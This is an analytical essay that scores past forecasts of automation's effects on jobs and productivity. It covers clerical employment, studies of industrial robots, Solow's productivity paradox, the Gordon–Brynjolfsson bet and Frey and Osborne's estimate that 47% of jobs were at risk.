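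Engineers had made this error in the 1930s, when the Technocrats divided a fixed output by rising productivity. Leontief, a Nobel prize-winning economist, and Duchin used far better data and assumed, more realistically, that demand would grow. But they too worked out how much labour a machine could save and then assumed that the saving would not change what people bought. In *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, Ayres, whose own survey had measured only what robots could do, and his colleagues Brautzsch and Mori (1987) noted that the model ignored how lower costs could raise demand. An earlier Austrian model, which Leontief had praised as the best available, also left this out.

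### Clerical jobs to 2000 and later

Clerical workers' share of American jobs doubled between 1940 and 1980, to about one in five. In their shorter 1986 report of the same title, Hunt and Hunt calculated the sources of the roughly 4 million clerical jobs the economy gained between 1972 and 1982. General economic growth accounted for about 3 million. Another 600,000 arose because industries with many clerks, such as finance, grew faster than others. The remainder, at most 450,000, arose because clerks' share of staff rose within industries. In finance, one of the heaviest users of computers, that share fell, but the industry's growth added more than six times as many clerical jobs as the fall removed.

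The Hunts concluded that total clerical employment would keep growing, though more slowly than employment as a whole, and was "extremely unlikely" to fall in the foreseeable future. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected clerical jobs to grow at about the average rate, while Leontief and Duchin expected them to fall slightly by 1995. The table compares these forecasts with the Census Bureau's household survey. The comparison is inexact because the survey changed its occupational categories in 1983.

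| Occupation | Leontief and Duchin, 1982–1995 | Outcome, 1983–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and typists | −7% | −32% |
| Bank tellers | −18% | −10% |
| Telephone operators | No change | −36% |
| Cashiers | +39% | +46% |
| All clerical workers except cashiers | −5% | +14% |
| All workers | +34% | +34% |

The Hunts made the best forecast of total clerical employment, which rose from 16.4 million in 1983 to 18.7 million in 2000, less than half as fast as employment overall. Leontief and Duchin were right that secretaries would decline, but they underestimated the fall. By 2000 many managers and professionals had computers on their desks and typed their own letters, which a calculation of typists' speed could not account for.

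Other clerical work more than made up for the loss. The number of receptionists rose from about 600,000 to 1 million, teachers' aides doubled, and insurance adjusters and similar investigators more than doubled. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in each bank branch but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Autor (2015) argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that forecasts which count only the tasks machines take over miss this effect, because automation can raise the value of the tasks people still do.

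The general decline came after 2000, as customers began to bank, book and pay online. Under the job categories used since then, office and administrative jobs fell from about 19.5 million in the early 2000s to about 18 million in 2010 and 17 million in the early 2020s. Their share of employment fell to 11.4%, the level Leontief and Duchin had forecast for 2000, only in the late 2010s. These categories exclude cashiers; if they were included, the share would have reached that level a few years later.

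The Hunts were therefore right for about fifteen years and then increasingly wrong. They had argued that nobody could usefully forecast occupations more than ten years ahead, and that planning for a possible fall in clerical jobs would be "sheer folly". But a woman who trained as a secretary at 20 in 1986 was only 34 in 2000, by which time a third of the jobs in her occupation had gone. A forecast that got the direction right but the date wrong might have been more useful to her than an accurate ten-year forecast for clerical workers as a whole.

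### Forecasts from France and from AI research

In 1978, the French senior civil servants Simon Nora and Alain Minc wrote *L'Informatisation de la société* for President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. They estimated that new computer systems would let banks operate with up to 30% fewer staff within ten years, and gave a similar figure for insurance companies. French banks computerised heavily, but they also opened accounts for more customers and sold them more services, and they employed at least as many people in 1988 as in 1978. French unemployment roughly doubled over the same decade, so anyone who looked only at the national rate could have thought Nora and Minc were right.

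In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nils Nilsson (1984), a leading AI researcher, argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human labour. He thought people should welcome this, since most would rather spend their time on something other than their jobs. They feared it instead, he argued, because they depend on jobs for income, and many also depend on them for a sense of purpose. His solution was to move towards an economy in which income depended less on employment.

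Nilsson gave no date or quantity, so his forecast can't be scored as the Hunts' can. The need for labour did not fall drastically over the next forty years, and American employment rose by about half. Nilsson had not changed his mind near the end of his career, when he again named employment as his main concern about AI in *The Future of Work*. Herbert Simon, by contrast, had expected people to stay in work however capable computers became.

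In January 1986, The New York Review of Books published an exchange of letters about robots and jobs. Roger Draper had written that robots would cause immense unemployment, because a robot replaces a worker while earlier machines only made workers more productive. David Slawson, of the University of Southern California, replied that every rise in productivity replaces workers, and repeated the purchasing-power argument of the 1930s. Draper accepted that prices would probably fall and leave customers with more to spend on other goods, but he asked why people would make those goods if robots could work in almost any industry.

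Draper's objection is logically sound, and Slawson's evidence from farming did not answer it, because farm machines could not do the factory and office jobs that displaced farm workers moved into. But Draper was wrong about the robots of his time. They could do only a narrow range of repetitive work in carefully arranged surroundings, and car makers remained their main buyers for decades.

### Measured effects of industrial robots

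Economists had little systematic data on robots until the 2010s, when they began to use counts by country and industry from the International Federation of Robotics. The best-known American study is *Robots and Jobs*, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (summarised in Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?*). They combined data on robots in 19 industries with the mix of industries in each local labour market. An area with many car factories, for example, was more exposed to robots than one that specialised in banking. They then compared changes in jobs and wages between more and less exposed areas from 1990 to 2007.

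A local boom could make factories both buy robots and hire people, which would hide any harm the robots did to workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured exposure by how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in several European countries, where American local conditions could not have influenced the decision. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of American adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and lowered wages by about 0.4%. After allowing for gains elsewhere, each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs nationally, for a total of about 400,000 jobs by 2007, or 0.3% of employment.

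These results support the Hunts' estimate of the size of the effect. If each of the 40,000 robots of 1990 had eliminated 3.3 jobs, the loss would have been about 130,000. The Hunts' forecasts of jobs eliminated and created by robots imply a net loss of 68,000 to 136,000. The agreement is partly luck, since they overestimated the number of robots and underestimated the loss per robot. The study gives less support to the Hunts' confidence, or Slawson's, that workers would adjust, because lower prices and new jobs elsewhere did not make up for the losses within 17 years.

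*Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, reported more favourable results. It compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and lowered prices. It found no significant fall in total hours worked, although low-skilled workers' share of those hours fell. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, studied German local labour markets using a method closer to Acemoglu and Restrepo's. It found that robots eliminated manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, so the number of robots alone does not determine whether employment falls.

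Research on automation in general has measured the responses that Leontief and Duchin left out. *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, by Autor and Salomons, uses four decades of data from many countries and treats productivity gains shared by the same industry in several countries as a sign of automation. Industries that automated lost jobs, but growth in the industries that bought their products, and in total demand, reversed the loss. Labour's share of income did not recover in the same way. Acemoglu and Restrepo, however, find that this balance has worsened in the United States. They attribute about three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to slower creation of new tasks for people and weaker productivity growth.

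Later American experience fits the view that robots have little effect on total employment. The Century Foundation reports that robot use in the United States more than doubled between 2009 and 2017, while employment grew steadily. This is weak evidence on its own, because the economy was recovering from a severe recession and would have added jobs anyway.

Some workers have suffered substantial losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports, in a summary of research on American robots, that the machines reduced men's employment 1.5 to 2 times as much as women's, and that assembly workers, machinists and transport workers lost the most. In their 1981 survey, Ayres and Miller had listed assemblers and machine operators among the workers most at risk. Both they and the Hunts had expected the car-making states around the Great Lakes to suffer more than the rest of the country.

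## Computers and productivity growth since 1987

In July 1987 Robert Solow, the MIT economist who had served on the 1966 automation commission, wrote in a *New York Times* review of a book about American manufacturing that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American businesses had been buying computers for more than thirty years, yet output per hour was growing about half as fast as in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists came to call this Solow's paradox. The argument over it produced many growth forecasts, which are easier to score than forecasts about jobs because the government publishes the outcome every quarter.

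### Explanations for the paradox

*Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, used figures available in the late 1990s, in which US output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997. Revised data for nonfarm businesses show a smaller slowdown, from about 2.8% a year before 1973 to about 1.5% between 1973 and 1995. Even so, output per hour doubles in 25 years at 2.8% growth but takes 47 years at 1.5%.

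The productivity slowdown began before most firms had computers, so computers did not cause it. The puzzle was why heavy spending on computers had not ended it.

Some economists blamed the productivity slowdown on faulty statistics. A cash machine, for example, lets a customer withdraw money at midnight, but this convenience hardly affects a bank's measured output. In 1994 the economist Zvi Griliches calculated that more than three quarters of computer investment went to industries, such as finance, whose output is hard to measure. But statisticians had also measured services badly before the slowdown began in 1973, so mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the error had become much larger.

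Others thought that firms still had too few computers to affect the national figures. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) examined the argument that computers were not "everywhere" in an economic sense, because they made up a small share of the capital stock. If computers earn 1% of national income and their stock grows by 20% a year, they add only about 0.2 percentage points (1% × 20%) to annual growth. If they earn 2% and their stock grows by 35%, they add 0.7 points. On this view, the effect would become visible as firms bought more computers.

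### The comparison with electric motors

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David proposed a third explanation: firms need decades to reorganise around a new technology. Werner von Siemens invented the dynamo, a machine for generating electricity, in 1866 (Econlib 2007), and Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. But electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and their share passed half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew very quickly during the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's station opened.

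The gains from electricity were delayed because factories had been built around steam power. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few owners wanted to rebuild a factory that still worked, so the change came only as old plants wore out or industries expanded.

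David's comparison suggested that the gains from computers would come. To predict when, a forecaster had to choose a starting date, and the history of electricity was little help in choosing one. Counting forty years from the first American commercial computer, delivered in 1951, gives 1991, shortly before productivity growth recovered. Counting from the first microprocessor, sold in 1971, gives 2011, in the middle of another slow period.

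### The J-curve

*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) examines the contrast between impressive new technologies and weak productivity growth. The three economists later explained how reorganisation distorts the statistics, an effect they called the productivity J-curve. Syverson describes it in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026). To use a major new technology well, firms must train workers, redesign procedures and restructure departments. This work is a form of investment, but standard accounts treat it as a cost and do not count what it produces.

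Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm assigns five of them to redesign the business around a new computer system, and output falls to 95. Statisticians record a 5% fall in productivity, although the five workers have been producing something valuable. When they return to their usual jobs, the new design raises output to 108. Statisticians now record a rise of almost 14%, while true productivity has risen by 8%. They also overstate the growth of total factor productivity in this later period, because they don't count the new design as part of the firm's capital.

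There is some independent evidence for the hidden investment. Around 2000, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that each dollar of computers a company owned was associated with roughly ten dollars of stock-market value. Computers alone could not be worth that much, so investors were probably also valuing the procedures and skills that companies had built around their computers.

The J-curve is hard to prove wrong as a forecast, because slow growth fits the first part of the curve and fast growth fits the second. Syverson writes that the period of understatement can last well beyond a decade, and that even persistently slow growth would not show that AI was having no effect. The forecast can be tested only if it gives a date by which growth should speed up.

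### Who expected the boom of 1995–2004

In the mid-1990s, forecasters at the White House and the Congressional Budget Office expected productivity to keep growing by 1 to 1.5% a year, close to its average since 1973. It grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. The forecasters had extended the recent trend, as Herbert Simon had for family incomes in the 1960s, but this time growth sped up instead of slowing down.

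Many academic economists made the same mistake. In 1997 Paul Krugman argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that the economy could not grow much faster than 2 to 2.5% a year for long. It grew by more than 4% in each of the next three years. Part of this growth came from falling unemployment, which could not have continued indefinitely, but most of Krugman's error came from underestimating productivity growth. In 1998 he predicted in the technology magazine *Red Herring* that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's economic effect was "no greater than the fax machine's".

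Alan Greenspan, the economist who chaired the Federal Reserve, recognised early that productivity growth had picked up. In 1996 unemployment was just above 5%, and several of his colleagues wanted to raise interest rates to prevent inflation. Greenspan noticed that hourly pay was rising while prices were fairly stable and profits were healthy. If pay rises by 3.5% and prices by 2%, firms can maintain their profit margins only if each hour of work produces about 1.5% more. Officially measured productivity growth was too low to fit these facts. Fed staff also found that the official data implied years of falling productivity in many service industries, which Greenspan thought implausible.

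Alan Greenspan persuaded the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee to leave interest rates unchanged in September 1996. Unemployment fell to 4% by 2000 while consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year, and statisticians later revised productivity growth for 1996 from about 1% to more than 2%. Greenspan had not published a number for future growth, so this was more a correct judgement about the present than a forecast. He compared several imperfect statistics and paid close attention to what companies were reporting, whereas most forecasters extended the trend in a single statistic.

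In 2000, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Fed, estimated that making and using information technology accounted for about two thirds of the acceleration in productivity since the first half of the 1990s. Solow told *The New York Times* that year that computers were now visible in the statistics. The estimate supports the explanation that firms had previously owned too few computers to raise national productivity much, because they were buying far more as prices fell. It also fits David's explanation, and the two are hard to distinguish using national figures.

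Robert Gordon of Northwestern University was the best-known doubter. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), he attributed part of the acceleration in productivity to the business cycle and most of the rest to the manufacture of computers and other durable goods. He found no lasting improvement in the remaining 88% of the economy, which implied that productivity growth would weaken when the boom ended. Instead, output per hour grew by more than 3% a year from 2001 to 2004, through a recession and a slow recovery. Later studies found large gains in retailing, wholesaling and finance. Gordon acknowledged the surge in *Exploding Productivity Growth* (2003).

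Unemployment also fell during the boom, from 5.6% in 1995 to 4% in 2000, contrary to the fear that faster productivity growth destroys jobs. Fortune (2014) reported that productivity grew by only 0.6% a year in the recovery after 2009, so companies needed more workers to meet demand, and unemployment fell from 10% to 6.1% despite weak economic growth. Syverson points out that earlier technological booms raised annual productivity growth by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. He thinks a rise of 5 to 10 points, which no economy has yet experienced, might eliminate jobs faster than people could find new ones.

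### Technologists and the "new economy"

Technology enthusiasts correctly predicted in the 1990s that computers would soon raise growth, while most economists expected no change. But few of the enthusiasts gave figures. One, quoted in The New York Review of Books, had toured American hangars, cornfields and laboratories for three months and reported that the new economy "works". The main evidence was how widely computers had spread. More than 80% of businesses were investing in them, compared with about 40% in 1977. But Solow had already pointed out that computers could spread without productivity rising.

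In July 1997, *Wired* published "The Long Boom", by Peter Schwartz, a futurist with a degree in aeronautical engineering, and the journalist Peter Leyden. "The Long Boom" described a world economy that could double every dozen years until 2020, which requires growth of about 6% a year. World output grew by between 3 and 4% a year, depending on how economists convert currencies. The 6% figure was not strictly a forecast, because Schwartz and Leyden presented their account as a scenario and listed ten developments that could spoil it, including a failure of new technologies to raise productivity.

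In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor and computer scientist Ray Kurzweil predicted continuous economic expansion for the ten years leading up to 2009. *Computers and Productivity in the Information Economy* mentions observers who expected computers to end the business cycle. The United States had a recession in 2001 and a much worse one from late 2007 to 2009.

These examples are too few to measure how accurate technologists were over the period. They suggest that the enthusiasts judged the direction of productivity growth in 1997 better than most economists did, but then greatly overestimated its size or duration.

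### Forecasts that the boom would last

By the early 2000s, most economists had raised their forecasts to match the boom. Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh, who had done some of the leading research on computers and growth, projected in 2004 that private-sector productivity would grow by 2.6% a year over the next decade, but it grew by about 1.5% a year. The slowdown began around 2005, before the financial crisis, so the crisis can't fully explain it.

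Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculated in *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox* that American output would have been about $4.2 trillion, or roughly a fifth, higher at the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace.

Gordon attributes the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004 to computers having given a one-time gain as firms installed them. He considers recent inventions much less important than electricity, plumbing and the mechanisation of work. Others think that good ideas still exist but have become harder to develop. The J-curve is a more hopeful explanation, in which firms were again making investments that nobody measured. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that total factor productivity, corrected for hidden investment in computers and software, was 11.3% above the official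 level in 2004 and 15.9% above it in 2017. On that estimate, the official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year after 2004. The slowdown was more than one point a year, so hidden investment explains at most a small part of it.

Gordon's general pessimism held up well over this period. In 2014, according to Fortune, he criticised forecasters who expected growth in GDP, the economy's total output, to rise from 2.1% to between 3 and 3.5% within two or three years. Growth averaged about 2.4% from 2015 to 2017. Yet even Gordon had been too optimistic about productivity. In *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (2010), he forecast that productivity in private businesses outside farming would grow by 2.05% a year between 2007 and 2027. It grew by about 1.75% a year up to the third quarter of 2026, and would have to grow by more than 6% a year until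 the end of 2027 for the average to reach his forecast.

Other economists then became too pessimistic. Fernald (2016), of the San Francisco Fed, estimated that the "new normal" for GDP growth was about 1.5 to 1.75% a year, and treated another burst of productivity growth like that of 1995–2004 as an upside risk. GDP grew by about 2.5% a year between 2016 and 2025.

Forecasters made all these errors because they gave too much weight to recent growth. The Economic Policy Institute's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* reports that projecting the past ten years' average growth over the next five produces a typical error of 0.87 percentage points a year for businesses outside farming. Using only the past year raises the error to 1.25 points, and using forty years lowers it only to 0.76. Growth in the boom and the slump that followed differed by about 1.4 points, so forecasters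 using even the best of these averages would have little warning of a change.

### The bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson

By 2021 Brynjolfsson and Gordon had made a public bet on their disagreement. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private American businesses outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The bet compares two ways of forecasting rather than the two professions, since both men are economists. Brynjolfsson reasoned mainly from what the new machines could do, and Gordon from the recent record of productivity growth.

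*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by a friend and business partner of Brynjolfsson, sets out both arguments. Gordon pointed out that productivity growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, so it would have to rise by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson expected AI to affect almost every industry and speed up discovery, although he warned that productivity might dip first. According to *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021), Gordon accepted that the pandemic would help a little by pushing firms to reorganise and use more digital tools.

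Brynjolfsson is ahead, with US output per hour growing by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Official data reported in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) show that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year for six and three quarter years, a total of about 15.8%. Growth of 1.8% a year for ten years comes to 19.5%. Brynjolfsson therefore needs productivity to rise by about another 3.2% by the end of 2029, or just under 1% a year, and Gordon wins if growth is slower than that.

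| Annual growth from late 2026 to the end of 2029 | Average for the decade | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6%, as in the recovery after 2009 | 1.7% | Gordon |
| 1.0% | 1.8% | Too close to call |
| 1.5%, as in 2007–2019 | 2.0% | Brynjolfsson |
| 2.2%, as since 2019 | 2.2% | Brynjolfsson |

To win the bet, Gordon needs a slump in productivity growth about as bad as the one in the early 2010s. That is unlikely but possible, since growth has changed by more than a percentage point before. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning in the question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*. That looks low given the latest figures.

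Revisions to the data could also matter. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) gave productivity growth for 2024 as 2.7%, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 3.0%. The growth that has put Brynjolfsson ahead is close to the American average since 1947, which the same release gives as 2.1% a year, and well below the rate during the 1995–2004 boom.

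### How much of the recent growth comes from AI

So far, most analysts attribute little of the recent rise in productivity growth to AI. Syverson dates the acceleration to mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. More people than usual were changing jobs and starting businesses as the pandemic eased, which may have moved workers to more productive firms. He concludes that AI was probably not the sole initial cause, though it may be contributing now. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve similarly find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

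Comparing industries gives a slightly more favourable result. Syverson compared the share of firms in each sector that used AI in 2025 with the change in that sector's contribution to national productivity growth since 2019. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors where more firms used AI, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. The main exception was retailing, whose contribution rose greatly although few of its firms used AI. Excluding retailing more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warns against dropping an inconvenient observation from such a small sample.

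Some of the growth may not reflect better technology. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) cites a measure from the San Francisco Fed that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. By that measure, productivity rose by 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025, compared with an official figure of 2.5%. The adjustment requires estimates of how intensively firms use their staff and equipment, so one year's result is weak evidence. The bet uses the unadjusted figures.

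Brynjolfsson argued in early 2026 that the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", as the J-curve would imply. His colleague Daniel Rock also expects him to win the bet, but thinks that any effect of AI visible in the national figures comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is too new. If Rock is right, the outcome of the bet will be little help in judging forecasts for generative AI.

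Workers' pay has grown more slowly than productivity. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation, less than half the rise in output per hour. Labour's share of business output was 53.0%, close to the lowest level since records began in 1947.

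## The estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk

In September 2013 two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne (now Maike Osborne), estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk of automation. US unemployment was still above 7% four years after the recession ended, and computers were learning from data to do work that nobody could write out as rules. The estimate became the best-known number in the automation debate of the 2010s. Frey and Osborne had not forecast mass unemployment, but many readers thought they had.

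### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) started from O*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation's tasks and skills. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt confident about. They labelled an occupation 1 if they judged that the best existing equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and 0 if not. They labelled 37 of the 70 occupations 1.

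They then looked for traits that would let a computer extend these judgements to other occupations. They believed that engineers would struggle for a decade or two with three kinds of work, and picked nine O*NET ratings to represent them:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often people work in cramped spaces.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
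- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Frey and Osborne's classifier gave each occupation a number, *f*, which depended on the labels of occupations with similar ratings. It converted *f* into a probability that the occupation was automatable:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

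An occupation with *f* = 0 gets a probability of 50%, one with *f* = 2 gets 88%, and one with *f* = −3 gets 5%. The program's results could also differ from the labels its trainers had assigned. It gave surveyors, whom they had labelled automatable, a probability of only 38%, and economists, whom they had labelled safe, 43%.

Finally, Frey and Osborne added up the jobs in occupations that scored above 70%, which they classed as high-risk. These made up 47% of employment. Occupations that scored between 30% and 70% made up another 19%, and those below 30% made up 33%. The 47% figure depends on the cutoff. Cleaners in homes and hotels scored 69% and janitors 66%, so nearly 4 million jobs fell just short of the high-risk group.

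To test the classifier, the authors trained it on a random half of the 70 labels, used it to predict the other half, and repeated this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled safe, it ranked the two correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the experts had applied the labels consistently, but it can't show that the labels were right, because nobody had yet automated the occupations.

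The method was a more elaborate version of the one Ayres and Miller used in 1981, when they asked companies what share of factory jobs a robot could do. Although one author was an economist, the 47% estimate counts as a technologist's forecast for scoring because it rested on a judgement about what machines could do.

### What they claimed about timing and unemployment

Frey and Osborne wrote that high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". That puts the deadline between 2023 and 2033, though the wording is loose enough that a defender could argue for a later date. They said they did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect adoption. They also considered only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, not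 any new jobs that might appear.

The 47% figure was therefore a forecast of what computers would be able to do, the first of the four links in a forecast about automation. It was not a forecast of any level of unemployment. Still, Frey and Osborne were partly responsible for the confusion. They opened the paper with Keynes's warning about technological unemployment, and elsewhere wrote that computers were "likely" to replace most transport, logistics, office and production workers, which is a stronger claim than that computers could replace them.

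Frey and Osborne expected a first wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, then a slowdown while engineers worked on perception and dexterity, with creative and social work automated last. They also expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers with little education.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In the best-known reply, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. They objected that each job consists of several tasks, and that these tasks often differ considerably between people with the same job title.

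Arntz and her colleagues used an OECD survey in which workers described the tasks in their own jobs. They matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American workers in the survey, estimated how the probability varied with a worker's tasks, and then calculated a new probability for each person. Frey and Osborne had given retail salespeople a probability of 92%, but only 4% of the salespeople in the survey did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Bookkeeping clerks had a probability of 98%, and 24% of those in the survey worked without either.

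The two methods can produce different numbers from the same technology and the same average risk. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers. Twenty-five do only routine paperwork, and their jobs have a 90% probability of automation. The other 75 also deal with customers, and their jobs have a 66% probability. The average is 72%, so Frey and Osborne's method puts all 100 jobs at high risk. Arntz and her colleagues would count only the 25 jobs that are individually above the 70% threshold.

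Using the same method, they found an average of 9% across 21 countries, ranging from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. In *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) later used more detailed data for 32 countries and estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk, with a probability of automation above 70%, and that another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%.

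Arntz and her colleagues were right that Frey and Osborne had hidden the variety within occupations. But their own estimate of 9% keeps Frey and Osborne's assumption that dealing with people protects a job, so it would rise sharply if machines learned to do that too. It is also a poor guide to job losses, because a machine can reduce employment without doing a whole job. If software takes over 60% of the work of 100 clerks and demand stays the same, the employer needs only 40 clerks, even though none of the original jobs was fully automatable.

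The argument about tasks is still the usual explanation for why AI has had so little visible effect on total employment. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without taking over whole jobs.

### Toby Walsh's survey of experts

Everything in the 2013 ranking depended on the 70 labels. In early 2017 the AI researcher Toby Walsh asked three much larger groups to label the same occupations, according to whether they were at risk within two decades. Walsh, in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment*, reported these averages:

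| Group | People | Occupations at risk, out of 70 | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 2065 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 2061 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 2039 |

Human-level AI here means a computer that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. People who expected it to arrive later also tended to classify fewer occupations as at risk. The gap between the two expert groups was small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between experts and non-experts was not.

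The experts were more cautious than Frey and Osborne, who had put 37 occupations at risk. The non-experts came very close to 37, but this was hardly an independent check, because Walsh recruited them through a news article that described Frey and Osborne's report before inviting readers to take the survey. He did not rerun the classifier with the experts' labels, so the survey does not show how far the 47% would have fallen.

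The experts' caution did not always make them more accurate. Only 31% of them thought computers would be able to replace technical writers within two decades, compared with 54% of non-experts. Walsh agreed with the experts because programs were a long way from writing long, detailed documents, but language models could write such documents within about six years. Frey and Osborne had given technical writers a score of 89%, so they and the public judged this occupation better than most of the experts did.

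### Growth in the occupations said to be at risk

Michael Handel made the most detailed American comparison of such warnings with employment data. In *Growth Trends for Selected Occupations Considered at Risk from Automation* (2022), a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, he tracked employment from 1999 to 2018 in 27 occupations that widely cited books and papers had given as examples of jobs threatened by robots and AI. He then compared the results with the Bureau's projections.

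Handel divided the occupations into two groups. In the first, which included translators, fast-food workers and cleaners, robots and AI were the main technological threat. Employment in these occupations grew by 13.9% between 2008 and 2018, while total employment grew by 6.6%. Earlier computers and the internet had also affected the second group, which included cashiers, telemarketers and travel ticket agents. Employment in that group grew by only 2.7%. Employment in the two groups combined grew by 7.5%.

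Handel also examined the occupations that had shrunk most. Only 81 of 669 occupations lost more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018, and the jobs they lost amounted to 3.8% of employment in 1999. These occupations included typists, file clerks, switchboard operators and sewing-machine operators. Most of the declines came from older technology or foreign competition and had little to do with AI.

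Handel's findings are good evidence against the claim that AI was already destroying jobs on a large scale in the 2010s. They are a weaker test of Frey and Osborne's estimate. Handel treated the 47% as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear in twenty years, but Frey and Osborne had not made that forecast. He also studied occupations that other writers had picked as examples, rather than all 702 on Frey and Osborne's list. The table shows some of his figures beside their scores.

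| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's score | Bureau's projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −11% | −51% |
| Loan officers | 98% | +10% | −4% |
| Cashiers | 97% | +4% | +3% |
| Paralegals | 94% | +26% | +14% |
| Warehouse and freight labourers | 85% | −1% | +27% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | +18% | +32% |
| Computer programmers | 48% | −3% | −41% |
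| Translators and interpreters | 38% | +22% | +49% |
| Journalists | 7–11% | −6% | −28% |
| Lawyers | 3.5% | +13% | +9% |
| All occupations | | +10% | +7% |

Fourteen of Handel's occupations were in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group. Their combined employment rose by about 9% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the average. But fast-food workers and warehouse labourers accounted for almost all of the increase, and employment in the other twelve occupations grew by only about 1%. A conclusion drawn from a few occupations therefore depends heavily on which ones are chosen.

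### Did high-risk jobs grow more slowly?

Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in the OECD study *What Happened to Jobs at High Risk of Automation?*, followed employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Total employment rose in all of them. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones. Countries with a higher average risk of automation in 2012 had faster employment growth afterwards, the opposite of what a forecast of technological unemployment would imply.

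US employment followed a similar pattern in the first decade after Frey and Osborne's paper, which had classed most office, factory, and transport and logistics workers as at risk. According to the Bureau's annual survey of employers, combined employment in these three groups grew by about 5% between 2013 and 2023, from roughly 39 million jobs to 41 million, while all other employment grew by almost 19%.

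The three groups fared differently, however. After allowing for a change in how statisticians classify stock clerks, office jobs fell by about 5% and factory jobs barely changed. Truck drivers kept their jobs, and jobs in transport and warehousing rose by about a quarter because online shopping required more people to pack and deliver goods.
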